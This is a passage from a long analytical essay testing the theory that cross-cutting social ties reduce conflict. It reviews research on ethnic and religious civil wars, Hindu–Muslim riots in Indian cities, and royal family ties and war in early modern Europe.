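Bormann and colleagues replied that linguistic difference still predicted war in three of Toft's four models, and that religion was not the stronger predictor in any of them. Some of those results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard that about one in ten results would meet even if language had no effect. But when they used a different list of large wars, language was a much stronger predictor than religion in three of the four models. Toft was probably right that the evidence is thinner for large wars, but it still does not support the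 view that religious difference is more dangerous than linguistic difference.

The dispute is also about what makes a war religious. Toft's data set covers 1945 to 2014 and includes 41 civil wars in which she considers religion central. According to her documentation, the role of religion is ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. In Kashmir, for instance, a secular nationalist movement was prominent when the uprising began, but Islamists largely supplanted it in the 1990s. Someone who classifies the whole war as religious would be using its later character to explain how it started.

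Toft also had a fair complaint about comparing pairs of groups, which is that the method misses wars between people of the same religion over how religious the state should be. In 28 of the 41 wars, the government and the rebels came from different linguistic or religious groups, which leaves 13 in which they did not. Those wars are a problem for Selway's index too. A survey that records only whether people are Muslim or Christian can't detect a division between Muslims who want a religious state and Muslims who don't, however deep it is. (The exchange has continued, and Toft has written a further response, *Getting Religion Even More Right*.)

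### Groups that differ in both ways

Coser's thesis predicts that a group will be most likely to rebel if it differs from the rulers in both language and religion, and less likely if it shares one of them with the rulers. The argument over which cleavage is worse is a side issue for the thesis.

The third version of Bormann and colleagues' model estimated the risk for groups that differ from the rulers in both language and religion, but their reply to Toft omits that estimate from its figure. Two of their other results give some indication of it. Groups that differed only in religion were clearly more likely to fight than groups that differed in neither. But they do not report a clear effect of religious difference in the second version, which held linguistic difference constant.

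Religious difference may matter mainly between groups that speak the same language, and add little where language already divides groups. That would reconcile these results. It would also count against the thesis, because a shared religion would then do little to prevent conflict between groups that speak different languages. But this inference is indirect, and Bormann and colleagues say only that their data can't show which difference matters more when both are present.

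Studies of religion in poorer countries support Coser more. Basedau, Strüver and colleagues (2011), in *Do religious factors impact armed conflict?*, collected data on every country in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2008, including the more than half that Selway's surveys did not cover. Conflict was more likely where religious and ethnic identities overlapped, and also where one religion was dominant. Religious polarization, meaning a division into a few large religious blocs, was linked to conflict only when combined with discrimination and existing tensions between religions.

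*Bad Religion?*, which Basedau published with Birte Pfeiffer and Johannes Vüllers in 2016, used data on 130 developing countries from 1990 to 2010. Overlap between religion and other identities again raised the risk of conflict, as did grievances among religious groups and calls for violence by religious leaders. The calls for violence don't explain much, since leaders often make them because a conflict is about to start. Overlap changes more slowly, so it is less open to this objection.

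The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Basedau and colleagues used country-level data and did not test whether an overlap between, say, language and region would have been just as dangerous. Perhaps any second division that coincides with ethnicity helps leaders mobilize a group, and religion is only one example.

In *The Challenger's Winning Coalition*, Birnir and Satana found that combatants in ethnic civil wars have increasingly appealed to religion, mostly in wars between groups that share one. They explain this as a response to competition for followers, in which a shared religion can help a rebel leader appeal to people outside his own ethnic group.

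### Distance from a changing government

Not all studies of ethnic groups find that the differences between them matter. James Fearon had earlier reported that a minority's linguistic or religious distance from the dominant group did not predict whether it rebelled. *Killing in the name of …?* compared ethnic groups distinguished by different markers and similarly found that the effect of discrimination on armed conflict did not depend on which marker set a group apart.

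A common weakness of comparisons between groups is that groups whose languages are very different from the rulers' may also be unusual in other ways. If many of them are small peoples in remote areas with no hope of winning a civil war, linguistic distance will look harmless even if it makes people angrier.

Guarnieri (2025), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, avoided this by comparing each African group with itself over time. A group's language hardly changes within a few decades, but the group in power can change. If a president whose language is close to that of the Blues is replaced by one whose language is very different, the Blues become more distant from the government. Guarnieri found that groups were more likely to fight over control of the government when a change of power increased their linguistic distance from it. She attributes the effect to groups' different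 preferences, including over public goods.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across groups, because permanent features such as terrain or an old feud can't explain a change within the same group. But a transition changes more than distance. The Blues may also lose jobs and contracts that a related president would have given them, and it is hard to separate the effect of that loss from the effect of a disagreement about what the government should do.

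Guarnieri's result is at most indirect support for the thesis. It suggests that having something in common with the rulers restrains a group, but speaking a related language is not the same as having friends or spouses on the other side. Her evidence would also fit an explanation based on shifting alliances, in which a group has a better chance of joining the next coalition if a closely related group is in power.

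### Do ethnic groups disagree about values?

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg's *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017) uses surveys from 76 countries to study people's norms, values and attitudes instead of their language or religion. One survey question was whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful (American Economic Association, *Diverse countries, diverse cultures*, 2017).

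Suppose a country has equal numbers of Blues and Greens. On the question about trust, 60 per cent of Blues say that most people can be trusted, and 40 per cent of Greens do. Two people picked at random from the whole country disagree half the time. Two people picked from the same ethnic group disagree 48 per cent of the time, since 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. The share of disagreement that lies between the groups is therefore

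1 − (0.48 / 0.50) = 0.04

Ethnicity accounts for only 4 per cent of the disagreement, although it helps predict a person's answer. More Greens than Blues would agree with a distrustful Blue in this country.

Desmet and colleagues found in their surveys that ethnic identity predicted people's values, but most of the variation in values lay within ethnic groups. Countries with many ethnic groups did not have more varied values than others. However, civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnic identity predicted values more strongly.

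This fits the thesis well. If people in every group disagree about the same things, a dispute over values will divide each group and give people allies in the others. But the causal direction is uncertain, as it is with Selway's surveys, because a war can cause two peoples to hold different views, especially on questions such as trust. Richer countries also had less overlap between values and ethnicity, so any estimate of the effect of overlap has to account for wealth.

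A recent preprint, *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict*, gives a different answer, using responses collected from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries between 2005 and 2022. It measured how far values differed between groups defined in six ways, including ethnicity, religion, education and region. It ran 54,600 versions of the analysis under a plan registered in advance, to prevent simply picking the version with the most striking result.

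Only differences between regions were consistently associated with bad outcomes, including a greater risk of civil conflict. Differences between ethnic and religious groups were mostly harmless.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the number of versions of the analysis makes it hard to attribute the result to a lucky choice of model. One explanation for the regional result is that people with unusual views who live together can demand self-government or secede, whereas people with the same views who are scattered across the country can't. As before, though, fighting in one part of a country may have driven the values of people there away from everyone else's.

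### What changes when the unit changes

Some of these disagreements arise because some researchers count groups and others count countries. Suppose that one country has ten ethnic groups outside the government and another has only one, and that each group has a 1 per cent chance of rebelling in any year. If the groups act independently, the first country has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one rebellion in a year, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. A researcher who compared groups would find no difference between the two countries, while one who compared countries would find the first nearly ten times as likely to have a rebellion.

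Diverse countries do not have many more wars than others. Wimmer, Cederman and Min agreed with Fearon and Laitin on this in *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (2009), which covered all independent states since 1945. The average group in a diverse country must therefore be less likely to rebel. That could be because such groups are small and would probably lose, or because they need one another as allies. Country-level results can't show which explanation is right.

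Studying groups also has a drawback. Bormann and colleagues measured how each group differs from the one in power, but not the ties between the other groups or the divisions within a group. Two groups might differ equally from their rulers in language and religion, while one is a compact population of poor farmers and the other includes landlords, labourers and city clerks. They would have the same scores in Bormann and colleagues' data, but if Gubler and Selway are right, rebels would have far more trouble recruiting from the second.

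### Class war instead of ethnic war

Class is the cleavage people most often hope will cut across ethnicity, because poor people in different ethnic groups share an interest. *Ethnicity, class, and civil war* (Siroky and Hechter, 2016) examines what happens when it does. Everyone belongs to a class and at least one ethnic group, and in Siroky and Hechter's theory, which membership becomes the basis for political action depends on how wealth is distributed.

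Suppose half the people in a country are rich and half are poor. If 80 per cent of Blues are rich and only 20 per cent of Greens are, ethnicity accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in wealth, by the same calculation as for values. Poor Greens can then blame the Blues for their poverty and be roughly right, and few Greens are rich enough to have different interests. If half of each group is rich, ethnicity accounts for none of the variation, and a poor Green has much more in common with a poor Blue than with a rich Green.

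Siroky and Hechter expected ethnic conflict in the first country and class conflict in the second. They tested this with data on cross-cutting cleavages, ethnic war and class conflict in over 100 countries, and report that the results support the theory.

This result gives Coser's thesis mixed support. Cross-cutting seems to weaken ethnic conflict, but it may also make class war more likely. In El Salvador, which had no deep ethnic division in the 1980s, left-wing rebels fought for about twelve years against a government backed by landowners and the army. If cross-cutting mostly turned ethnic wars into class wars, it would have little effect on the total number of wars. Selway's finding that it reduced civil war onset suggests that it does more than replace one kind of war with another, although his main result concerned religion rather than class.

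Counting only ethnic wars makes cross-cutting look more protective than it is. Ethnic wars are hardest to tell from class wars where class and ethnicity coincide. Rebels who appeal to the poor in a country where most of the poor are indigenous may be fighting a class war, an ethnic war or both.

### Ranked groups

In 1985 the political scientist Donald Horowitz distinguished ranked ethnic groups, where one has more status or power than the other, from unranked groups, where neither is above the other and each has its own elite. Ranked groups are an extreme case of reinforcing cleavages, because you can infer people's class from their ethnicity. Coser's thesis implies that this arrangement should be dangerous, and Siroky and Hechter's theory implies that ranked groups should fight along ethnic lines.

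Manuel Vogt, one of Bormann's co-authors, found nearly the opposite. His book chapter *Cleavage Types and Conflict in Multiethnic States* compares states where European colonists settled permanently, many of them in Latin America, with former colonies that the Europeans left and with other multi-ethnic states. The settler states were extremely unequal, yet they had fewer and less lethal ethnic civil conflicts. They also had more peaceful ethnic protest and campaigning. The results held for the years just after independence, and when Vogt allowed for the possibility that conflict had shaped the cleavages.

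Vogt found a similar pattern across multi-ethnic states in general. Ethnic civil war was more likely where groups were more segmented (less integrated into a common society) and where they were less clearly ranked. A stable hierarchy reduced the risk of war over the central government, while segmentation raised the risk only of wars of secession.

A likely reason is that rebels fighting for control of the state need money, educated organizers and preferably some army officers, and a subordinate group has few of these. In an unranked society, each group has leaders who could plausibly run the country. People at the bottom who share villages and workplaces with those above them would also struggle to secede, since they may have no territory of their own.

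None of this requires the subordinate group to accept its position. The settler states had more peaceful protest, which suggests that many people did not accept it. A country where indigenous people felt fairly treated and one where they saw no chance of winning would look the same to someone who counted only wars.

This is a problem for the cross-national evidence in favour of the thesis. Latin America's shared Catholicism puts it at the top of Selway's index for ethnicity and religion, but Vogt's results imply that rank has also made ethnic war less common there. In a statistical model without a measure of rank, peace that resulted from rank could therefore appear to result from shared religion. Samples of about 100 countries include many from the region, so the error might not be small.

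Ethnic ranking does not always prevent conflict, however. Wimmer and colleagues found that rebellion was more likely where the government excluded a large share of the population on ethnic grounds. In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, settlers made up only about one in twenty people, and their refusal to share power led to a guerrilla war in the 1960s and 1970s. Exclusion may be most dangerous when the excluded group is large and has its own leaders, a combination that is less common in long-established hierarchies.

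Vogt's finding also applies to stable hierarchies. When one collapses, mass violence can follow, as it did in Rwanda. Under Belgian rule, the Tutsi minority ranked above the Hutu majority. Hutu leaders overturned this order between 1959 and 1962, and many Tutsi fled. In 1990 an army made up largely of Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda, and in 1994 Hutu extremists organized a genocide that killed at least half a million Tutsi. The two groups spoke the same language, mostly belonged to the same churches, lived on the same hills and often intermarried.

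## Hindu–Muslim riots in Indian cities

Studies of civil war leave out most riots, because riots kill fewer people and usually set civilians against each other. Riots are in some ways a better test of the thesis, because researchers can compare violent and peaceful cities within one country. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney made this comparison in India in *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002). He concluded that cities stay peaceful when Hindus and Muslims belong to the same associations, and that friendliness between neighbours gives much less protection.

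### Where people died

Varshney and a colleague recorded the Hindu–Muslim riots reported in the *Times of India* from 1950 to 1995. *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (Varshney 2001), from the same project, reports 7,173 deaths. Fewer than 4 per cent of these were in villages, where most Indians lived. Eight cities with about 5 per cent of India's population had nearly 46 per cent of the deaths, and Bombay and Ahmedabad alone had almost a third.

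The newspaper probably missed some deaths. The data record 136 deaths in the 1987 Meerut riots, while Paul Brass, in *Development of an Institutionalised Riot System in Meerut City, 1961 to 1982* (2004), cites unofficial counts of 163 and 329. But undercounting is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the worst cities and the rest.

Varshney inferred that the main causes must be local, and he paired three violent cities with three peaceful ones that had similar shares of Muslims. He matched Hyderabad with Lucknow, another city with a history of Muslim rule, and Ahmedabad with Surat, which is also in Gujarat. He matched Aligarh in the north with Calicut in the south on population share alone, as each was 36 to 38 per cent Muslim.

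"Peaceful" here means that riots were rare. Riots killed 194 people in Surat over the whole period, more than the 160 killed in Aligarh, but 192 of the Surat deaths came in a single outbreak in 1992.

### Rumours in Aligarh and Calicut

From 1989 to 1992, Hindu nationalists campaigned to destroy a mosque at Ayodhya, which a crowd pulled down in December 1992. Hundreds of people died in riots across India during the campaign, but Calicut had no riot. Rumours spread there that someone had thrown pigs into mosques and that Muslims had attacked a famous Hindu temple at Guruvayur, but newspapers investigated and helped to discredit them. The city also had peace committees with members from both religions and all the parties, including the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the Muslim League. The committees passed information to officials and gave angry people somewhere to speak,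 and residents formed smaller committees in their neighbourhoods.

In December 1990, two of the largest Hindi newspapers reported that Muslim doctors and nurses were murdering Hindu patients at the university hospital in Aligarh. The story was false, but many people believed it. Gangs stopped a train outside the city, dragged Muslims off it and killed them, and nearly seventy people died in several days of violence. Aligarh had neighbourhood committees too, but most had members of only one religion. Their members stood guard at night, collected weapons and heard rumours that nobody present could disprove.

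Calicut's peace committees worked much like the go-betweens in a feud, and Varshney traced them to associations that already existed. The city had 10,000 to 12,000 traders, and nearly all belonged to a trade association. In 11 of the 26 associations registered with the traders' federation, the leading officers came from different religions. A Hindu rice wholesaler told Varshney that payments of $30,000 or more might be outstanding between him and Muslim businessmen, with no legally enforceable note.

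Calicut's unions were also mixed. Most Muslim workers voted for the Muslim League, but they tended to join unions linked to the Communists or the Congress party because they thought those unions would win them better wages. Most of the city's roughly ten thousand porters, about 60 per cent Hindu and 40 per cent Muslim, belonged to these unions. Calicut is about as close as a real city comes to Coser's picture of people who give only part of their lives to each group.

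Aligarh's porters had no association, and its union offices barely functioned. Hindus and Muslims both owned workshops in the city's lock industry but did little business with each other. Muslim manufacturers had borrowed from Hindu moneylenders until Muslim savings societies began to replace them. The traders' association had members of both religions, but it split in the 1980s over whether to support a political party.

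Calicut's BJP leader admitted to Varshney that hostility between Hindus and Muslims would win his party votes. He held back because voters might punish the party for starting it, though he would have been happy to respond if radical Muslims started it. His restraint came from the electoral risk that other people's ties created, not from divided loyalty.

### Everyday contact and organized ties

Varshney distinguished everyday contact, such as visiting each other or letting children play together, from organized ties through business associations, unions, parties and clubs. Calicut had more of both than Aligarh. In his survey, 83 per cent of people in Calicut said that Hindus and Muslims often ate together, compared with 54 per cent in Aligarh. For children playing together, the figures were 90 and 42 per cent. He surveyed only 100 to 140 households in each city, but these gaps are too large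 to come from sampling error alone.

Everyday contact between Hindus and Muslims was still fairly common in Aligarh, but it did not prevent riots. Varshney thought that such contact was easy to destroy. Older residents remembered much more mixed neighbourhoods in the 1930s and 1940s. But politicians began using thugs in the 1930s, and frightened families started moving to areas where most people shared their religion. An association is harder to break up this way because its members have something to lose. Traders who depend on suppliers of the other religion, for example, will lose money if the city divides. An association's officers can also reach hundreds of members and the police within hours.

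He also had an argument about size. To connect every pair among N people takes

K = N(N − 1) / 2

links. A village of 500 people has about 125,000 pairs, while a city of 700,000 has about 245 billion. Each person can keep up only so many friendships, so these cover a tiny share of a large city, and someone who hears a rumour from across town probably knows nobody there to ask. Connecting the leaders of Calicut's 26 trade associations takes only 325 links. The formula explains less than it seems to, since peace has never required everyone to know everyone else, but it does suggest why informal contact might be enough in a village and too little in a city.

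In Surat, all 192 deaths in 1992 were in the shantytowns, where recent migrants worked long hours in small workshops and had few associations. The old city, where Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, had arson and looting but no deaths. Its residents quickly set up watch committees, checked rumours and kept in touch with officials. The shantytowns were also poorer and newer, so associations may not explain the whole difference. John Darby found a similar pattern in Greater Belfast. Churches, schools and parties were segregated in all three of the mixed communities he studied, but the one that stayed quiet had mixed sports and social clubs.

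### Peace may have come first

Riots can destroy associations, and people may join mixed ones only where they already feel safe. Varshney answered that most of the associations were older than the riots in his data. They dated from the 1920s to the 1940s, when Mahatma Gandhi's independence movement set out to unite Hindus and Muslims.

However, he also found that the movement had more success in building mixed organizations where Hindu–Muslim rivalry did not already dominate local politics. Where people were quarrelling over caste, or where Shia and Sunni Muslims were at odds, it was easier to bring Hindus and Muslims together. Towns with less hostility between the two religions therefore got more of the associations, and some of their later peace may have had the same source. (This history does suit Coser in another way, since quarrels inside each religion seem to have made a single split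 between them less likely.)

### The people who organize riots

Brass thought associations were irrelevant. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003), he argued that cities with frequent riots have an "institutionalized riot system", a network of people who know how to start one. Some keep minor incidents in the public eye, others spread rumours or recruit thugs, and "conversion specialists" turn an incident into a riot when the political moment is right. In *Politics by other means*, a review of the book, Hansen (2006) noted that riots in Aligarh kept recurring in the same four or five localities.

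His account of Meerut in 1961 shows how little personal ties can do to stop a riot. Hindu students marched on a Muslim college one day, and a larger crowd headed for Muslim shops the next. A Muslim lawyer and several prominent Muslims from the Congress party went to reason with the marchers, many of whom they knew. One of them, a politician hoping to stand in the coming election, slipped away. The police then charged the Muslims who had come out to defend their streets, and the Hindu crowd began burning and killing. The official death toll was 14.

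Brass relied mainly on what the lawyer remembered 22 years later. If that memory was accurate, the story is a problem for Varshney's argument as well as for the view that friendships prevent riots. Prominent Congress members had joined the first march, so the party, which had both Hindu and Muslim members, had people on both sides and restrained neither. Varshney could fairly reply that a few notables in the same party are very different from thousands of traders who depend on each other.

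Aligarh was relatively peaceful from about 1980 to the end of the decade. *Brass on anti-Muslim violence in India* (2020), a commentary on his work, attributes such calm to police who act for the whole public instead of for a party. Aligarh's traders' association split during the same decade, so stronger associations can't explain the peace.

Hansen thought Brass's theory came close to a tautology, since a riot in a town without a riot system can count as the first step in building one. In the same set of reviews, A. R. Momin objected that Brass generalized from one unusual city and neglected cases in which people had prevented riots. He wrote that alert officials and local leaders had thwarted riot organizers in Bhiwandi in 1992 and Surat in 2002.

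Brass and Varshney agree on more than their tone suggests. Like Brass, Varshney found links between politicians and criminal gangs in every violent city he studied, and he said his argument applied better to riots than to state-backed massacres. As in Bosnia, leaders and armed men did much to start the violence. Brass and Varshney disagree over whether ordinary people's associations can stop these leaders and armed men.

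### Governments that need Muslim votes

Steven Wilkinson compiled the riot data with Varshney but drew a different conclusion from it. In *The Electoral Incentives for Ethnic Violence* (2004), the opening chapter of his book *Votes and Violence*, he argued that politicians often plan riots to win elections, and that state governments, which control most of India's police, can stop the riots if they choose.

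Electoral competition can encourage riots in towns but discourage them at the state level. In a town, the race is usually between two parties, one of which has Muslim support, and the remaining Hindu voters decide it. A riot can persuade them to vote along religious lines. In most states, several parties compete, and a government that lets rioters kill Muslims may lose Muslim votes to a rival or lose a coalition partner that depends on those votes. Wilkinson (2005), in *Communal Riots in India*, reported that states with more parties had fewer riots between 1961 and 1995, after he controlled for social and economic conditions and for earlier violence.

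He weighted parties by their vote shares, dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Four equal parties count as 4, while one party with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each count as about 1.9. In 2002 the 15 major states averaged 4.4 parties by this measure. Gujarat was one of three states below 3, and it had some of India's worst anti-Muslim violence that year.

Varshney replied that there were too many exceptions to Wilkinson's theory, including deadly riots under Congress governments. Wilkinson answered that his theory was about which voters a government needs, whatever its party, and that Congress politicians had both started and stopped riots. Varshney also objected that some towns contain several constituencies, so how close the race was in one might have nothing to do with a riot in another. Wilkinson dropped those towns, about a dozen of 167, and got the same result.

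Later evidence also supports a political explanation. Bhalotra, Clots-Figueras and Iyer (2023), in *Ethnic conflict*, used very close elections, in which it is nearly a matter of chance whether a Muslim wins. Electing Muslim legislators greatly reduced Hindu–Muslim conflict, mainly in richer states and those with stronger police forces.

Wilkinson's argument is the mechanism of shifting alliances again, and it could work in a city where no Hindu had a Muslim friend.

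It also weakens the comparison between Aligarh and Calicut. When the Ayodhya mosque was demolished, the Muslim League was part of the coalition governing Kerala, Calicut's state, so the state government had a strong reason to keep order whatever the traders did. But the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, Aligarh's state, relied heavily on Muslim votes in December 1990, and the killings in Aligarh happened anyway. A difference between state governments also can't explain why Surat was calmer than Ahmedabad, since both are in Gujarat.

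### Medieval ports

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha looked for a source of Hindu–Muslim cooperation that long predated modern riots. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean because it followed the pilgrimage to Mecca, which only Muslims could join. Hindus in the ports could neither copy nor seize the Muslims' trading network, and they would have lost business if the Muslims had left. Almost any Muslim could become a trader, so competition among Muslims kept prices down and Hindus shared in the gains. Jha contrasts these traders with trading minorities such as the Chinese in Indonesia, whose wealth others could take.

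He identified 59 towns that had been medieval ports. About one in ten had a Hindu–Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about four in ten other towns. After he allowed for geography and history, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have any. Between 1950 and 1995 they still had less than half as many riots. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, conditions that many theories predict will increase violence.

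Peace in the nineteenth century can't have caused trade in the thirteenth, so the design rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. Muslim traders might still have settled where people were already tolerant, so Jha used natural harbours. Storms made sheltered inlets valuable to medieval ships, and 81 per cent of the ports had one nearby. Inlets also have no obvious connection with how tolerant the locals were. Estimates based only on harbours also pointed to fewer riots, but they were imprecise. Only one of the six estimates for the chance of having any riot was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

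Other comparisons are more persuasive. Thirteen of the medieval ports later silted up and lost their shipping but had a similar reduction in riots, so present-day trade can't be the reason. Ports active in 1907 had no reduction, so simply being a port doesn't explain the result. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could take over the business stage by stage, tended to have more riots than other towns. So did towns with Mughal mints, where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for the same patrons.

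Jha also found that the difference in rioting between ports and other towns was largest shortly before elections in states with few parties, when governments had least reason to protect Muslims. During the violence in Gujarat in 2002, the state's medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have riots. Local ties there passed a harder test than Varshney expected them to, since many people considered the state government complicit.

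### Ties that people need

Jha's results fit Varshney's, but they raise the possibility that associations are partly a by-product of trade. Two of Varshney's three peaceful cities, Calicut and Surat, were medieval ports, and all three of his violent cities had been centres of Muslim political patronage. In a 2005 survey, households in districts whose headquarters had been a medieval port were about 9 percentage points more likely to belong to a business group or union. Muslims there made up around 18 per cent of the population but nearly 40 per cent of small traders. They were also more likely than Muslims elsewhere to join religious and social organizations, so the higher membership was not limited to mixed groups. The survey can't separate the effect of the associations from the effect of people doing different jobs.

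The evidence is therefore strongest for ties between people who need something from each other that they can't easily take by force or supply themselves, which is a narrower category than "contact" or even "shared membership". Associations probably help by giving such people a way to act together when a rumour spreads. Living side by side offers much less protection, and working in the same trade may make matters worse if it makes people rivals. Even a useful tie can disappear without a quarrel, as it did in Aligarh when the moneylenders' Muslim customers began to borrow from each other.

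## Royal marriages and war in Europe

Before 1918, European monarchs often decided whether their states went to war, whereas Calicut's traders could help stop a riot but did not decide whether one would start. Many monarchs also had relatives on foreign thrones. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) compared the family ties of Europe's Christian monarchs with the wars between their states from 1495 to 1918. They found that wars between two rulers' states became more frequent and lasted longer after a relative who connected the rulers died.

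If ties work by making people hold back, they should prevent a war only when the people with those ties have a say in the decision. A Serb with Muslim friends could at most refuse to fight, and the women who linked villages by marriage in stateless societies often could not even do that. A king could hold back his whole state. Even when Britain's Parliament and cabinet decided whether to declare war, the king was in charge of conducting it. Researchers can also date the loss of a royal tie and compare the years before and after it.

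### How to measure kinship between rulers

Benzell and Cooke linked every living royal in a large genealogy to his or her parents, children, siblings and spouse. The distance between two rulers is the smallest number of links that connects them. If ruler A's daughter is married to ruler B's son, A is linked to the daughter, the daughter to the son, and the son to B, so the distance is 3.

They measure closeness as 1 divided by this distance, which gives 1/3 in the example, and as 0 for rulers with no living connection. A one-link change therefore affects closeness more between close relatives than between distant ones. Going from two links to three lowers it by 0.17, while going from nine to ten lowers it by about 0.01.

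A second measure uses every path between two rulers, so additional paths reduce the distance, just as electrical resistance falls when current can take several routes. If two rulers are linked by one path of two links and a separate one of five, the distance is 1 / (1/2 + 1/5), or about 1.4. If the person in the middle of the short path dies, the distance rises to 5 on both measures.

The 2018 working paper of the same title covers 865 pairs of states. On average, the two states in a pair were at war with each other in 4 per cent of years, but for Austria and France the share was a quarter.

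### Why they studied deaths

A simple comparison showed no consistent relationship between family ties through living relatives and war. Benzell and Cooke thought this was misleading because dynasties often arranged marriages to end or prevent a war, so the pairs that intermarried may have been the most likely to fight.

Suppose one pair of kingdoms has a serious dispute in 20 per cent of years and another pair in 8 per cent, and every unsettled dispute leads to war. The first pair's royal families intermarry, which lets the kingdoms settle half their disputes. The second pair's families don't, and those kingdoms settle none. The first pair is then at war in 10 per cent of years and the second in 8 per cent, even though marriage halved the first pair's risk.

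Deaths largely avoid this problem, since rulers did not choose when a relative would die of illness. The Dutch scholar Erasmus warned in 1516 that a marriage could not secure lasting peace, because the bond broke when husband or wife died. Benzell and Cooke identified 274 people who were on the shortest path between two rulers when they died. Each connected about 16 pairs of rulers on average. The leading causes of death were old age, illness and childbirth. Benzell and Cooke left out twelve deaths that might have been political, including that of a duke hit by a cannonball. They then compared each pair of states with itself at other times, and allowed for anything that affected all of Europe in a given year.

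### What happened after a death

A typical death reduced closeness by 0.06, roughly the difference between being four links apart and five. Such a death raised the chance that the two states were at war in a given year by 1.65 percentage points, give or take 0.8, a large increase on an average of 4 per cent. War remained more common for about eight years, roughly the time the two families took to regain most of their former closeness.

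The chance of a war starting in a peaceful year rose by 0.29 percentage points from a base of 0.9 per cent. The chance that an existing war would continue into the next year rose from 81.4 to 85.5 per cent. If those continuation rates stayed constant throughout each war, the average length would rise from 5.4 years to 6.9.

The study's best-known estimate is for two rulers whose only link is a marriage between their children. Losing that link would raise their yearly chance of war by 9.2 percentage points in the working paper, or 9.5 in the published version, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Family ties* (2021). This is an extrapolation, since most deaths changed the closeness between rulers by much less.

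A typical death raised the chance of a war starting by about a third and lowered the chance of an existing war ending in a given year by about a fifth. This suggests that royal relatives did more than act as go-betweens, a role that should have shortened wars more than it prevented them. Relatives at foreign courts could also supply information. The Habsburg ruler Ferdinand's daughter Catherine, for instance, was married to the king of Poland and regularly reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. A daughter abroad could also serve as a hostage. The evidence from deaths cannot show which of these functions mattered most.

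### Whether the deaths worked only through the network

A royal death might cause a war by leaving a court in disarray, whether or not the dead person linked two rulers. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at deaths of rulers' close relatives in general, and found no rise in war afterwards. They also assigned imaginary deaths at random 10,000 times, and closeness between rulers never appeared to reduce war as much in these trials as it did with the real deaths.

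Benzell and Cooke also found that war was already somewhat more common just before the deaths that broke a connection, which makes it less clear that the deaths led to war. They suggest that some of these people were too ill to keep up their role in their last year or two, or that historians sometimes date a war from the skirmishes that preceded it. Both explanations are plausible but hard to check.

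The other result concerns the rulers among the 274, whose deaths could start wars over who succeeded them. When Benzell and Cooke left out these deaths, the estimated effect of closeness fell by nearly half, from 0.275 to 0.150. By their figures, a typical death then raises the yearly chance of war by about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.65. They stress that the effect is still large, and part of the drop may be due to chance. But succession disputes could explain much of the main result.

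The effect was larger when they counted only people who died outside both countries and belonged to neither ruling dynasty. This result doesn't settle the question, because a vacant throne in one country can lead other countries to fight each other. The death of the Austrian ruler Charles VI in 1740 led to a war in which France and Britain fought on opposite sides.

The study also shows only what happened when rulers lost ties they already had. Benzell and Cooke tried to measure the effect of new marriages, using pairs of rulers whose firstborn children happened to be of opposite sexes, but too few of these children married each other to give a clear answer.

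### Marriages that led to disputed successions

Erasmus's main objection to royal marriages was that they gave princes claims to each other's lands. Some evidence supports this concern. With living ties held constant, the chance of war was about 3 percentage points higher between rulers who shared an ancestor within three generations. No natural experiment supports this estimate, so the evidence is weaker than it is for living ties. Still, it suggests how a marriage could restrain two kings but leave their grandchildren with rival claims to a throne.

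Benzell and Cooke reply that the share of rulers with a common great-grandparent stayed roughly constant over the centuries, so disputes of this kind did not cancel out the benefits of growing kinship. This is a fair point about the long-term trend, but it doesn't show that the average marriage prevented more war than it eventually caused. The data also leave out some of the most successful marriages, because Benzell and Cooke excluded years in which one person had inherited both crowns and the two states by definition could not be at war with each other.

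Kinship could also spread a war. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant rulers rarely intermarried, so family ties came to reinforce the religious division. In 1619, Protestant nobles in Bohemia rejected their Habsburg king and chose Frederick V of the Palatinate. Frederick was the son-in-law of James I of England and a grandson of the Dutch leader William the Silent, and his wife was a niece of the king of Denmark. England, the Dutch Republic and Denmark were all eventually drawn into the Thirty Years' War, while the Spanish Habsburgs aided their Austrian cousins. Coser's thesis predicts this danger, since the ruling families had many ties within each religious camp but few between the two camps.

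### The cousins of 1914

Living family ties connected 11 per cent of pairs of monarchs in the 1580s and over 95 per cent in the 1910s. Benzell and Cooke estimate that this growth explains 48 per cent of the fall in war between the sixteenth century and the period after 1800. The share of years at war fell by 1.63 percentage points, from 2.99 to 1.36 per cent. They attribute 0.78 points of that fall to closer family ties, multiplying the rise in average closeness (0.045) by the effect they found after 1800 (0.173).

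The result depends on which centuries are compared. War averaged 4 per cent over the whole period, so it must have been more common between 1600 and 1800 than before, even though kinship was already growing.

The obvious objection is that Europe's most closely connected generation of monarchs fought the First World War. George V of Britain was a first cousin of both Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, and Nicholas had married another of Wilhelm's first cousins. Wilhelm complained that the other two had betrayed him, and said of Queen Victoria, who had died in 1901, "If my grandmother had been alive, she would never have allowed it."

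A defender of the thesis can answer that monarchs no longer decided whether to go to war. Of the 16 monarchies scored by an index of limits on rulers' power, 11 had a monarch with unlimited authority in 1816. By 1900 only two did. This defence works for George V, whose ministers made the decision, but less well for Wilhelm and Nicholas, who still had considerable power.

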